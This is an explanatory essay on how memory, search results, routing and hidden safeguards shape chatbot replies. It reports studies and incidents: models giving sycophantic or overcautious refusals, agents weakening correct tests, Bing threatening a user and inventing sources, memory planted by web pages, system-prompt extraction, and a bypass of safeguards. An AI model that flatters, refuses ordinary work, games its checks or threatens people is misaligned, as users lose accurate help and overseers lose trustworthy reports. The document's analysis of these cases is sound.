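The study couldn't test the memory features of commercial apps, and its sample of 38 students was small and unusual. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant change, so current models may not respond to a memory profile the way Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

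### Memories that intrude

Memories can also affect answers to unrelated questions. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models invented but realistic sets of memories, about ten per user. In 200 test cases, the memories that could distort the answer came from a different part of the user's life than the question, such as school experiences when the question was medical. An irrelevant memory distorted the median model's answer in 53% of these cases, compared with 4% for GPT-5.2 and 91% for one version of Qwen3. In another 200 cases, the memories recorded a belief or trait of the user's and the question required an objective answer. The median failure rate was about 97%, and even GPT-5.2 failed in 59% of these cases.

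These numbers don't show how often memory causes failures in ordinary chats. The researchers used a search procedure that favoured cases likely to make models fail, and they counted a case as failed if any one of three replies failed. If each reply independently had a 22% chance of failing, that counting rule alone would raise the failure rate to about 53%.

Even so, the memories clearly caused much of the problem. Randomly shuffling memories among the test cases made irrelevant intrusions 2 to 12 times rarer. Turning memory off also substantially reduced failures on objective questions, but some remained, so the models were already somewhat sycophantic without it.

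Pulipaka and colleagues tested a strict filter that supplies only the memories that closely resemble the question. Intrusions fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the models failed to make full use of helpful memories in 97% of the cases that called for them, up from 20%. The maker of a chat app therefore has to accept some intrusions or lose much of the benefit of memory.

*OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems retrieved many entries even when a question was unrelated to any earlier topic, and that models then gave those entries too much weight. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) also observed this problem in a large commercial assistant. Their method for choosing which preferences to apply, described in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, fixed 80% of the bad cases they had observed there.

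Notes about earlier tasks can change a model's behavior, as can memories of the user's personality or beliefs. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep such notes. Agents with notes from legitimately repairing outdated software tests went on to weaken tests that were correct. Someone who saw only the later session might conclude that the model was inclined to cheat, without knowing that notes from legitimate work had contributed.

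### Same question, different user

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) examined a simple version of this problem, whether replies vary with a user's first name. ChatGPT's memory can store the name, which often suggests something about the user's background. According to the paper, such differences could reinforce stereotypes across hundreds of millions of users without any single user noticing. Someone reading one shared chat can't notice them either, because the chat doesn't show what a user with another name would have received.

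*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 on five questions about the US midterm elections. For each question, every model got the same ten search results, and only a short memory about the user changed. Hagar ran 3,000 trials and recorded which sources the models cited.

A memory that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources, which most users would probably want. A memory that the user was a Republican moved citations to the right by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A memory that the user was a Democrat had a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant, perhaps because the citations already leaned left. A memory that the user was a college professor or a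 real estate broker made no significant difference, although those jobs are good clues to a person's politics in the United States.

Hagar also included a placebo, a memory that the user kept a houseplant on their desk, and it had no detectable effect. This doesn't conflict with the result from the synthetic conversations, because those contained tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens and the placebo was only one sentence.

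The most worrying result came from a memory that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. Each set of search results included one article with a false claim or conspiracy theory. With this memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited that article in 54% of its answers, up from 24%. The three OpenAI models never cited it, with or without the memory, and the average increase across all six models was 6.3 points. The memory combined distrust with a specific theory, so it's unclear which of them mattered, and a model may cite an article to correct it. But if someone posts an Opus 5.5 answer that cites a conspiracy site, the user's memory could easily be part of the reason.

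*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates the user's group from the user's stated opinion, both of which a political memory can contain. A model that adapts to a group label alone has to infer what a member of that group would think, which is a form of stereotyping. The paper concludes that a model's political stance can shift with what users disclose. A political answer posted as the model's own opinion may therefore partly reflect what the user had disclosed.

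Personal context can also make a model leave out important information. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on 100 everyday questions written by Claude Opus 5.5 and reviewed by Cahyono. For each question, the user needs two or three facts to make a safe or sensible decision. All five models omitted such facts more often when given one added memory that the user prefers short, simple answers.

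| Model | Answers missing a critical fact, neutral memory | With "prefers short, simple answers" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. The user asked for some shortening, but short answers can still be safe. In one case, a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator out of the rain. With this memory, Gemini included a warning about distance in 23 words. When a web page had planted a stronger preference in its memory, for very short answers without warnings, its whole reply was "Under an eave or awning," with no mention of carbon monoxide.

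Twenty of the questions were about choices that depend on the user's own values, like the bakery user's question about resigning. With neutral memory, the models almost never made the choice for the user without explaining the trade-off. When the memory included a preference for short answers, Gemini did so in 38% of replies and DeepSeek in 33%. In custom instructions, the bakery user asked for short, direct answers and no hedging, which is very close to the memory that Cahyono tested. An enthusiastic yes is therefore roughly what we would expect from some of these models, even without the request for encouragement.

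A personal detail may also affect whether a model agrees to help at all. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave models 176 harmless tasks that required tools. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of them when the prompt included nothing about the user, and 46.0% when it included a short biography ending "I have a mental health condition." The same biography without that sentence, which mentioned only an office job, films and travel, raised refusals to 38.1%. More than half of the increase therefore came from ordinary details, and discrimination or excessive caution about mental health could explain only the rest.

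The mental health sentence had a modest extra effect on most models, and the effect was not always statistically reliable. Yildirim put the biography in the user's message, so an app that supplied the same fact as a memory might get a different result.

### "Create an image of how I treat you"

Some of the most popular shared conversations are about personal context. In October 2024, the writer Tom Morgan suggested that people ask ChatGPT to tell them something they might not know about themselves, based on all their interactions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reposted the idea with the words "love this", and a Reddit post about it soon had 10,000 upvotes, according to TechRadar's *New ChatGPT prompt goes viral with Sam Altman’s approval*.

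Willison explained that ChatGPT could at the time draw only on the current conversation, its saved notes and the user's custom instructions. It could not look back over everything the user had ever told it, although the prompt relied on that ability. For a user with few notes, most of the answer must have come from what the model had learned about how insights about people generally sound. Willison compared the answers to horoscopes, which work because people tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves as accurate.

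The Daily Dot quoted a reply to a later prompt of this kind, which described the user as striving for "excellence, depth, and control" because they fear irrelevance. That could describe almost any ambitious person. One person said they had taken the prompt offline because it had made someone cry. Other users said the accuracy depended on how much a person had told ChatGPT.

Memory is a better explanation for specific details. In Tom's Guide's *I asked ChatGPT to draw my life with this viral prompt*, a casual user got a picture of a life made up of weight loss, hockey and golf. Nobody would guess that combination from the prompt. Such portraits can be lopsided, though, because the app can remember only what people bring up, and someone who asks about golf twice may never mention their children.

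Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to use past chats, so the assumption behind these prompts is now closer to the truth. In January 2026, users began asking for "an image of how I treat you". In *How overworked is your ChatGPT?*, Gusain (2026) describes pictures of chatbots exhausted under piles of paperwork or chained to computers, and calls the results "eerily accurate".

Memory might include the type of work a user asks for, or a note that the user is often impatient. It can't include a recollection of being overworked, because the model keeps nothing between calls and doesn't run while the user is away. The prompt itself makes treatment the subject of the picture, and the tired robot is a familiar joke that a model could draw for someone with no history. People also tend to post the funniest results. To see what memory contributed, someone could run the prompt several times for different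 users, with memory on and off, then check whether the users' friends could match the pictures to the right people.

### Personas that seem to persist

Other users come to believe that their chatbot has woken up. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* addresses people whose ChatGPT, Claude or Grok has chosen a name, often "Nova", and expressed gratitude for its new identity. When the same persona appears in a new chat, the user may share the conversation as proof that it has a continuing self.

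Someone who has talked to "Nova" for weeks might open an empty chat, type "hello", and get a reply from Nova that mentions a poem they wrote together. Memory can explain this. A saved note with the name and the poem would be enough for the model to continue the character. The user's own recent messages to Nova, which ChatGPT's 2025 profile included, might also be enough. The shared link would show only "hello" and the reply.

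Memory explains much less about why these personas appear. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay based on a search through at least hundreds of Reddit accounts, reports a few cases from early 2025 and a sudden increase at the start of April. ChatGPT gained memory of past chats on 10 April, a little too late to have started the increase. Users say it contributed, but the essay names an update on 27 March as the more likely cause. The dates of the cases are rough because they rely on when people posted and what they remembered. The early cases may also have involved memory, since ChatGPT already had saved notes.

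Better evidence comes from "seeds", prompts that users pass around to awaken a persona. In the essay's test of a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, about half produced a character of the expected kind, so the visible text of a chat can apparently be enough to produce one. Users also keep "spores", files that describe a persona in enough detail to restore it later. Some have moved their personas from ChatGPT to other companies' models, where ChatGPT's memory isn't available. They put a description of the character back into the context by hand, as memory does automatically.

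Which model someone uses still matters. According to *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, almost all the cases began with ChatGPT, probably with GPT-4o, which adopted such personas without being asked. Users could get most other models to adopt them too, but only by deliberately trying.

Users' reports of a bond don't show that the app remembered them, either. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions for one group, a survey-based profile for another, and nothing about the person for a third. How close people felt to the AI depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Five days of advice is much less contact than months with Nova, but the result suggests that users can grow familiar with a chatbot that remembers nothing about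 them.

### When training was the main cause

On 24 April 2025, two weeks after ChatGPT gained memory of past chats, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model very sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Given the timing, it was reasonable to suspect that memory was a cause.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the GPT-4o update's sycophancy mainly to training. In one stage, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable replies, so they probably made the problem worse.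 The company's first explanation, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), had similarly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI adds that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. This is limited reassurance, because the company also admits that its launch process had no test for sycophancy. The update's improvements also included better use of memory, so training and memory weren't entirely separate causes. Still, OpenAI responded by restoring an earlier version of the model, and its account doesn't mention deleting or switching off anyone's memory.

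It would therefore have been wrong to dismiss that weekend's screenshots as the product of custom instructions. Many people with different histories were getting the same flattery at once, which points away from personal context. But this doesn't show whether the model or the system prompt had changed, because a change to either reaches everyone. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started rolling back the model, which took about 24 hours. A screenshot from that Monday could show either the sycophantic model under a corrective prompt or the older model that replaced it.

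## How do search results and other tool outputs shape a reply?

Unlike custom instructions and memory, which belong to the user's account, search results come from whatever other people have put on the web. The user usually hasn't read them, and a reader of the shared chat may see only a few links or nothing.

### From query to answer

The model decides whether a question needs a search and writes the query. Once the app returns the results, the model either answers or searches again. In the version AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers developers, each result consists of a title, a link and a short extract. If the results aren't good enough, the model can reword its query using what it just found, so an odd result in the first search can affect the second.

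Search results depend heavily on how the query is worded. In the bakery chat, a search for people who quit their jobs to open a bakery would mostly find people who were happy to write about it. A search for how often new bakeries close would return very different results. The user didn't type either query, and the shared page may not show either one.

Links under a reply are also an incomplete record of what the model read. According to OpenAI's web search guide for developers, a reply cites only the most relevant references, and the full list of addresses the model consulted is often longer. Developers can also limit a search to as many as 100 websites or block as many as 100, and the reply doesn't have to mention either restriction. ChatGPT's own settings may differ from these options, but a reader who opens every link in a reply could still miss the page that influenced it most.

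### Why Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk

The searches for Musk's opinions that xAI tried to stop in mid-July 2025 became public within two days of Grok 4's release. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and told it to answer in one word. The app displayed the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views", and Grok answered "Israel". Gizmodo counted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages as sources for the answer. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that 54 of the 64 citations concerned Musk's views, so at least 25 of the web pages must have been about them too.

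In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reports getting the same answer on his first attempt. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)". The "from:elonmusk" operator limits the results to Musk's own posts. A screenshot of the answer would have shown a single word, but readers who opened Willison's shared link could expand Grok's reasoning and see the searches, with the 10 web pages and 19 posts they had returned.

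Others found the same pattern on different subjects. TechCrunch saw Grok search for Musk's views on US immigration, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* describes a similar search about New York's mayoral election, but adds that Grok didn't cite Musk in most of AFP's tests. Shapiro's *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* (2025) reports that Howard used a new chat with no custom instructions. That setup, and the number of people who got the same result, make personal context an unlikely cause.

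Small changes to the question seemed to matter:

| Question | What Grok looked up | Answer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who do you support" in the conflict, one word only | Musk's stance, on the web and X | "Israel" | Willison |
| The same question, asked by another user | Grok's own earlier statements | "Palestine" | Willison |
| "Who should one support", one word only | three web searches and two on X | a long reply with a comparison table | Willison |
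| "Situation" instead of "conflict" | no references to Musk | not given | Shapiro |
| The best type of mango | no references to Musk | not given | The Decoder |

In the first two rows, the same words produced opposite answers for two users, so a single run with new wording, as in the next two rows, can't show that the wording made the difference. The word "you" plausibly mattered, because it makes the question about Grok's own opinion, but showing this would take many runs of each version. The evidence for "situation" is especially weak. It comes from an article that Shapiro wrote with ChatGPT's help, which wrongly says xAI later fixed the problem by removing an instruction to follow Musk.

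### What the prompt contained and what Grok inferred

Grok apparently had no such instruction. Willison asked it for its system prompt and the instructions to its search tool, and neither text mentioned Musk. Under the system prompt, Grok was supposed to find sources representing all sides when a controversial question needed a search, so someone who had read the prompt would have predicted roughly the opposite of what Howard saw.

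But the prompt did identify the model as "Grok 4 built by xAI". Willison guessed that the model had learned in training that Musk owned xAI, and so often turned to Musk when asked for its opinion. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a line of reasoning that makes the same connection: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered."

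On 15 July xAI gave essentially the same explanation. The company wrote that when a user asked "What do you think?", Grok reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion but, knowing that it was xAI's model, searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company.

So the prompt named Grok's maker, and the model inferred that it should consult the maker's owner, Musk. The prompt also told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, which may have led it to favor Musk's posts over a newspaper, although xAI doesn't mention this possibility.

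xAI had an obvious interest in an explanation in which nobody had ordered Grok to follow Musk. Still, the second row of the table supports it. A hidden instruction to consult Musk would hardly have led Grok to search for its own earlier statements, whereas a model looking for an opinion to call its own might try either. Training could have contributed too. If xAI had rewarded answers that Musk would like, the model might have learned to look for his views.

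AFP's example suggests that the inference could affect an answer even when the search found nothing useful. Grok wrote that Musk's latest posts didn't mention the mayoral election. It then described the proposals of the Democratic candidate, Zohran Mamdani, and still added that a $30 minimum wage could conflict with "Elon's vision".

xAI changed the prompt twice. By 13 July it had told Grok not to base its preferences on its developers' public statements. The line added on 15 July also ruled out the stated beliefs of "past Grok", which covers the run that ended in "Palestine". After that, an answer in which Grok disagreed with Musk was partly evidence of the new instruction.

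### A surname from a meme

On 13 July, Riley Goodside posted the result of asking Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, to return only its surname. According to Tech Issues Today (2025), several users tried this and got the answer "Hitler".

xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), was that Grok has no surname and therefore searched the internet for one. It found a viral meme about the time it had called itself "MechaHitler", during the antisemitic replies on X a few days earlier. This is easy to believe. The meme was less than a week old, so the model could hardly have learned it in training.

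Someone who saw only Goodside's question and Grok's answer could reasonably have taken the answer as a second sign that the model identified with Hitler. According to xAI, Grok gave that answer because it had looked up the earlier incident.

To prevent this, xAI told Grok that outside sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted" about its identity, behaviour or preferences. Grok was to rely on what it already knew about itself and avoid searching, and xAI later added "even when asked". But a user who asked Grok about its latest scandal might then get an uninformed answer and mistake the restriction on searching for a cover-up.

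### When a chatbot finds its own transcripts

Grok's surname is an example of a feedback problem. Someone publishes a strange conversation, news sites report it, and a chatbot retrieves the reports when another user asks a related question. The new reply seems to confirm the old one but is partly copied from it.

Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same problem in February 2023. Marvin von Hagen, one of the students who had extracted its rules, posted them on Twitter. Five days later he asked the chatbot what it knew about him, according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*. In the transcript reproduced in *Bing* (Willison, 2023), the reply begins with two searches, one for "Marvin von Hagen" and one for "Bing Chat". Bing then named his university, gave his Twitter follower count, mentioned his posts about its rules, and called him a potential threat.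 It said it would not harm him "unless you harm me first".

Much of this has a visible source. The personal details and the posts about the rules almost certainly came from the searches. Von Hagen himself had raised the subject of harm by asking whether Bing cared more about protecting its rules or about not harming him. Bing called the rules "confidential and permanent", a phrase from the leaked prompt, though the search may also have returned it because von Hagen had published the prompt. The threats, including a promise to report him to the authorities, are harder to trace to the context, so the model probably contributed most to those.

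Bing had no memory of von Hagen, and its information about him came from the web. If a screenshot had left out the two search lines, Bing would have seemed to remember him and to have resented him for five days.

A long session doesn't seem to explain this case, though Microsoft blamed Bing's erratic behaviour especially on sessions of 15 or more questions. The reply opens with "Hello, this is Bing", which the leaked rules reserved for the start of a conversation. The Associated Press also found that Bing became defensive after only a handful of questions about its past mistakes.

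Press coverage had a similar effect when users supplied it. A Reddit user, mirobin, had Bing read an Ars Technica article about Kevin Liu, the other student who had extracted its rules. Bing's replies became hostile and cited invented article titles and links as evidence that the story was a hoax. When mirobin repeated the test, the replies still rejected the article but were more civil. Edwards (2023), in *AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article*, had two other people try the test, and Bing's replies to them also called the article false. Harrison Dupré's *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist* then reported that Bing's replies had become hostile toward Edwards for writing about the first reaction.

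These tests are fairly good evidence that the model responded badly to criticism in its context, but much weaker evidence that it held a lasting grudge, because each article gave Bing something new to object to.

When a chatbot repeats coverage of itself from search results, the reply can also look like self-knowledge. Dazed quotes a chat in which a user asked Bing why it had deleted a message. Bing answered that, according to some web search results, it had been having problems and "going off the deep end". Without the mention of search results, the answer would have read as Bing's own admission.

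The clearest example of the loop began in March 2023, when someone on the forum Hacker News joked that Google would shut down its chatbot Bard within a year. A user asked Bard when it would be shut down, and Bard cited the joke as evidence that it already had been. The user posted the reply on Twitter, and news sites wrote about the mistake. Microsoft's chatbot Bing then told users that Google had shut down Bard, citing one of those articles. The Verge's *Google and Microsoft’s chatbots are already citing one another* (2023) traces the chain. The articles Bing had found included Windows Central's *Google Bard says it's 'already shut down' in obvious mistake* (2023), so Bing was using a report of the error as evidence that the claim was true.

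Anyone who checked Bing's answer would have found a forum comment, a reply from Bard and several news articles, all of which traced back to one joke.

Search results can also spoil an attempt to reproduce a viral chat. Once news sites had reported that Grok looked up Musk's views, Grok could find those reports in its searches, and they might have affected its later behavior. Tests from the first day or two are therefore better evidence than tests from a week later.

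Published transcripts can also reach a model through training. Bing had declared its love for Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist. In an essay excerpted by Longreads, he recalls that readers kept sending him screenshots in which other chatbots seemed hostile to him. More than a year later, a version of Meta's Llama 3, which had no connection to Bing, produced a long rant ending "I hate Kevin Roose." The model may have learned from text about the Bing episode that a chatbot is supposed to dislike Roose. But Roose's evidence consists of conversations that people chose to share, and they had little reason to send him polite ones. Any of those chatbots that could search the web might also have drawn on search results about the episode rather than on training.

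### Memory, location and connected accounts

Two users can type the same question and get different search results, because ChatGPT can word its search query using the user's location and a diet saved in its memory. OpenAI explains that if someone with an internet address in the San Francisco area asks for good restaurants nearby, ChatGPT may search for "top restaurants San Francisco". Someone reading a shared chat that lists only vegan restaurants could mistake the user's diet for a strange preference of the model's.

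Memory can therefore affect a reply twice, first by changing what the search finds and then by changing how the model uses it. Hagar's election experiment kept the search results fixed, so it measured only the second effect. In a real app, a memory that the user distrusts mainstream media could also lead to a query that finds more conspiracy sites. The total effect might be larger than Hagar's figures, or smaller if the search engine ranks such sites low.

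Connected accounts, such as Gmail, add material that no outsider can look up. Personal agents, which carry out tasks through a user's connected accounts, have made this access common in 2026.

Suppose the bakery user had connected their email, and the app had found a message from the hospital offering a year's unpaid leave with a guaranteed job afterwards. The enthusiastic yes would then be much more reasonable than it looks. Hidden context can make a reply look worse than it was, as well as better. A reader who asked the same model the same question without the message might get a cautious answer and wrongly conclude that the model was inconsistent.

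Even the user may have trouble repeating the test, because the mailbox will have changed. According to OpenAI, disconnecting an app stops future access but doesn't delete past conversations that used its content. An old chat can therefore include an answer based on emails that ChatGPT can no longer read. Third parties can also plant text in web pages, documents or memories to influence what a model says.

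### Image requests that the app rewrites

When a user asks a chat app for a picture, the image model may receive a different prompt from the one the user typed. In February 2024, Google's Gemini app used a separate image model, Imagen 2. *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (Tom's Guide, 2024) explains that the chatbot added its own interpretation to the user's request before sending it to Imagen 2.

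Users soon found that requests for German soldiers of the Nazi era produced racially diverse groups, and that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white men. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* attributes both to the rewriting, which was meant to make the pictures more diverse. ChatGPT had done something similar with its image model, DALL-E 3. There were sensible reasons to do this, since an app often doesn't know who is using it or what sort of person they want to see, and image models tend to reproduce the stereotypes in their training data. For example, an early version of the image generator Midjourney usually drew a pouting white woman when asked for "a woman".

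Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people three weeks after launching the feature. Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, gives two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for requests where that was clearly wrong, and the model had become far more cautious than intended. Raghavan writes of "tuning" and doesn't mention rewritten requests. He also treats the model's refusals as a separate problem, while Platformer blames the rewriting for them too.

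If the chatbot had added an instruction to vary the soldiers' race, Imagen 2 was following its instructions correctly, and the picture showed very little about what it had learned of German history. If Google had trained the preference into Imagen 2, the picture was evidence about that model. Brookings notes that Meta's image generator drew racially diverse Founding Fathers, but the resemblance doesn't show that Meta's app was also rewriting requests. A screenshot with the user's words above the picture makes it look as though the image model received those words. Someone would have had to send them to Imagen 2 unchanged to learn what it would have drawn from them.

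## Which model answered, and did the app add or block anything?

Apps also change text conversations after the user presses send, as they do when they rewrite image requests. They can send a message to a different model from the one the user selected, which is called routing. They can also add instructions to the message or replace the model's reply. A screenshot may not show any of these changes.

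### When Opus answers for Fable

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests for possible misuse. Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead when a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation (using a model's replies to train a competing one). The company promised to tell users whenever this happened, and in its early data, more than 95% of sessions had no switch.

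According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, when a flagged message causes a switch to Opus, the user sees a notice and the app labels the reply with the model that wrote it. The model menu then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back, so one flagged message can lead to Opus writing every later reply, even on harmless subjects. If someone posts a screenshot of the tenth such reply as a sample of Fable's writing, the notice may be far above the part they captured. A shared link may not identify the model either, since Yan and colleagues found no model version on Claude's share pages in 2025.

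The classifiers also check everything else the model reads, including memory, files, search results and material from connected accounts. If a user asks Fable how to secure a home network and the search returns a page of working attack code, that page could trigger the switch. Another user with the same question but different search results would get an answer from Fable.

Anthropic describes similar arrangements for two of its Opus models in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The table combines information from the two help pages.

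| Selected model | Flagged subject | Model that answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | virology, toxicology, drug and molecular design | Opus 5 |
| Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | some work on building frontier AI models | an Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | virology, toxicology, molecular design, some work on frontier AI models | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5, Opus 5.5 | higher-risk offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 |
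| Opus 5, Opus 5.5 | attempts to extract the model's reasoning | none |

Anthropic's system prompt for Opus 5 dated 9 November still gives a rate of "less than 5% of sessions". The figure is part of a quotation from the June launch post, which Claude can repeat to a confused user. The original post named Opus 4.8 as the replacement, but the quotation names Opus 5, so someone evidently updated the model name without changing the figure.

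Anthropic had changed the classifiers at least twice by then. In June, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding. In August, the company relaxed the rules on biology, which had blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in testing. The two changes have opposite effects on the overall rate, so it could have been higher or lower in November than in June.

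An average also hides large differences between users. Vals AI, a company that tests models, reported in June that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the ones it refused and 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Opus 4.8 apparently supplied the correct answers to more than a third of the questions, so anyone who shared the higher score as proof of Fable 5's scientific knowledge was crediting it with those answers too.

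Professional testers also had trouble seeing these switches. Some used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which recorded each switch in a separate log rather than in the answer. On the API, a flagged request gets a refusal unless the developer has set up a replacement model. Someone reproducing an app conversation over the API might therefore get a refusal where the original user got a helpful reply, even though both had selected Fable.

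### The safeguard that users weren't supposed to see

For its first day, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that gave users no notice. If a user asked for help building the most advanced AI models, Fable would still answer, but the app would deliberately make the answer worse. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic disclosed this safeguard in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document.

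Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the methods Anthropic listed. One was modifying the prompt, which is a form of hidden context. Another was using steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes. A third was light fine-tuning, a small amount of extra training that changes the model's behaviour. With the second and third methods, even someone who had the complete context and the correct model name couldn't have explained the weak answer, because these methods change how the model processes the same text.

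Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and on 10 June the company apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. In a statement that Willison quotes, it said it had hidden the safeguard because users can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be sturdier and takes longer to build. A hidden one could be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. That is an advantage, but hiding the safeguard also made some of Fable's answers useless as evidence of its ability. If an AI engineer posted in launch week that Fable was surprisingly poor at designing training systems, the safeguard may have caused the poor results.

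### ChatGPT's automatic choices

OpenAI has used routing for ordinary questions as well as risky ones. In 2025 ChatGPT could send a hard question to a "thinking" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and an easy one to a faster model. Two users on the same setting could therefore get answers of very different quality because one user's wording made the question look harder.

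OpenAI has since ended automatic switching to thinking models for users on the Free and Go plans, on 11 December 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. In March 2026 it made the switching an option in a settings menu for most paying users, as Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026) shows. A free user who complained that winter that ChatGPT had become worse at maths could have been right even if no model had changed, because hard questions no longer went to the stronger model automatically.

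ChatGPT may still switch to another model when a user reaches a limit on thinking, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. A subscriber on the $200 plan who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking. The menu option "Latest" also doesn't show which model answered, because OpenAI changes what it refers to with each release.

**Sensitive chats.** In September 2025, OpenAI also began testing a system that switched models when a conversation became emotional. Users discovered it before the company had fully explained it. Lex, in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined data that the ChatGPT app exchanged with OpenAI's servers and found messages going to an undocumented model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". A day after the first findings appeared on X, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed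 the test in a post that Willison (2025) reproduces. Turley said the system chose a model for each message, the switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

The Decoder reported that the app did not automatically tell users which model had answered. Asking "which model are you?" wasn't very reliable, because the router could send that new message to a different model from the one that wrote the puzzling reply.

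OpenAI had first presented the idea as a response to acute distress, but Lex found that harmless personal messages and questions about the model's persona or awareness also triggered a switch. These results come mainly from one user's analysis, although others confirmed similar switches. They matter for the chats about awakened personas. Someone who had talked to "Nova" on GPT-4o for months and then asked whether Nova was conscious might have received the answer from a stricter model instead of GPT-4o. The sudden formality would then have looked like a change in Nova, or like proof that OpenAI had suppressed it.

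The model that received sensitive messages also changed. By October 2025, OpenAI was planning to send them to GPT-5 Instant instead of a reasoning model if the user had selected the automatic setting or a model without extended reasoning. In mid-October 2026, OpenAI's help page still said that ChatGPT could "switch automatically for safety". OpenAI had removed that sentence by late November, but the switching may have continued.

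Users can also change models partway through a chat. Anthropic tells Opus 5 that earlier messages may name a different model or knowledge cutoff and still be accurate. If one transcript contains both "I'm Claude Fable" and "I'm Claude Opus", both statements may be correct.

The models in such a transcript also influence each other, because the second receives the first one's replies. If the first model has been playful for twenty turns, the second may continue in that style, because it uses the earlier replies to predict how the next one should sound. The last reply in a mixed transcript is therefore weak evidence about the model that wrote it, even when the label is right.

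### Reminders in the middle of a chat

Anthropic also adds text to ongoing conversations. The Opus 5 prompt lists six kinds: a cyber warning, a system warning, and reminders about images, ethics, IP (presumably intellectual property) and long conversations. Anthropic sends one when a classifier fires or some other condition is met, and it doesn't publish the conditions.

The long-conversation reminder is meant to help Claude keep to its instructions as a chat gets longer. Suppose a novelist who has been working with Claude all afternoon types "What do you think of chapter nine?" The app adds the reminder to the end of that message without showing it on the novelist's screen. Claude then receives the question and Anthropic's instructions as a single message from the user.

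Users can also type official-looking instructions at the end of a message, so Anthropic tells Claude to be cautious about such text and promises that real reminders will never loosen its restrictions. If Claude suddenly becomes more permissive late in a chat, a real reminder is therefore an unlikely explanation.

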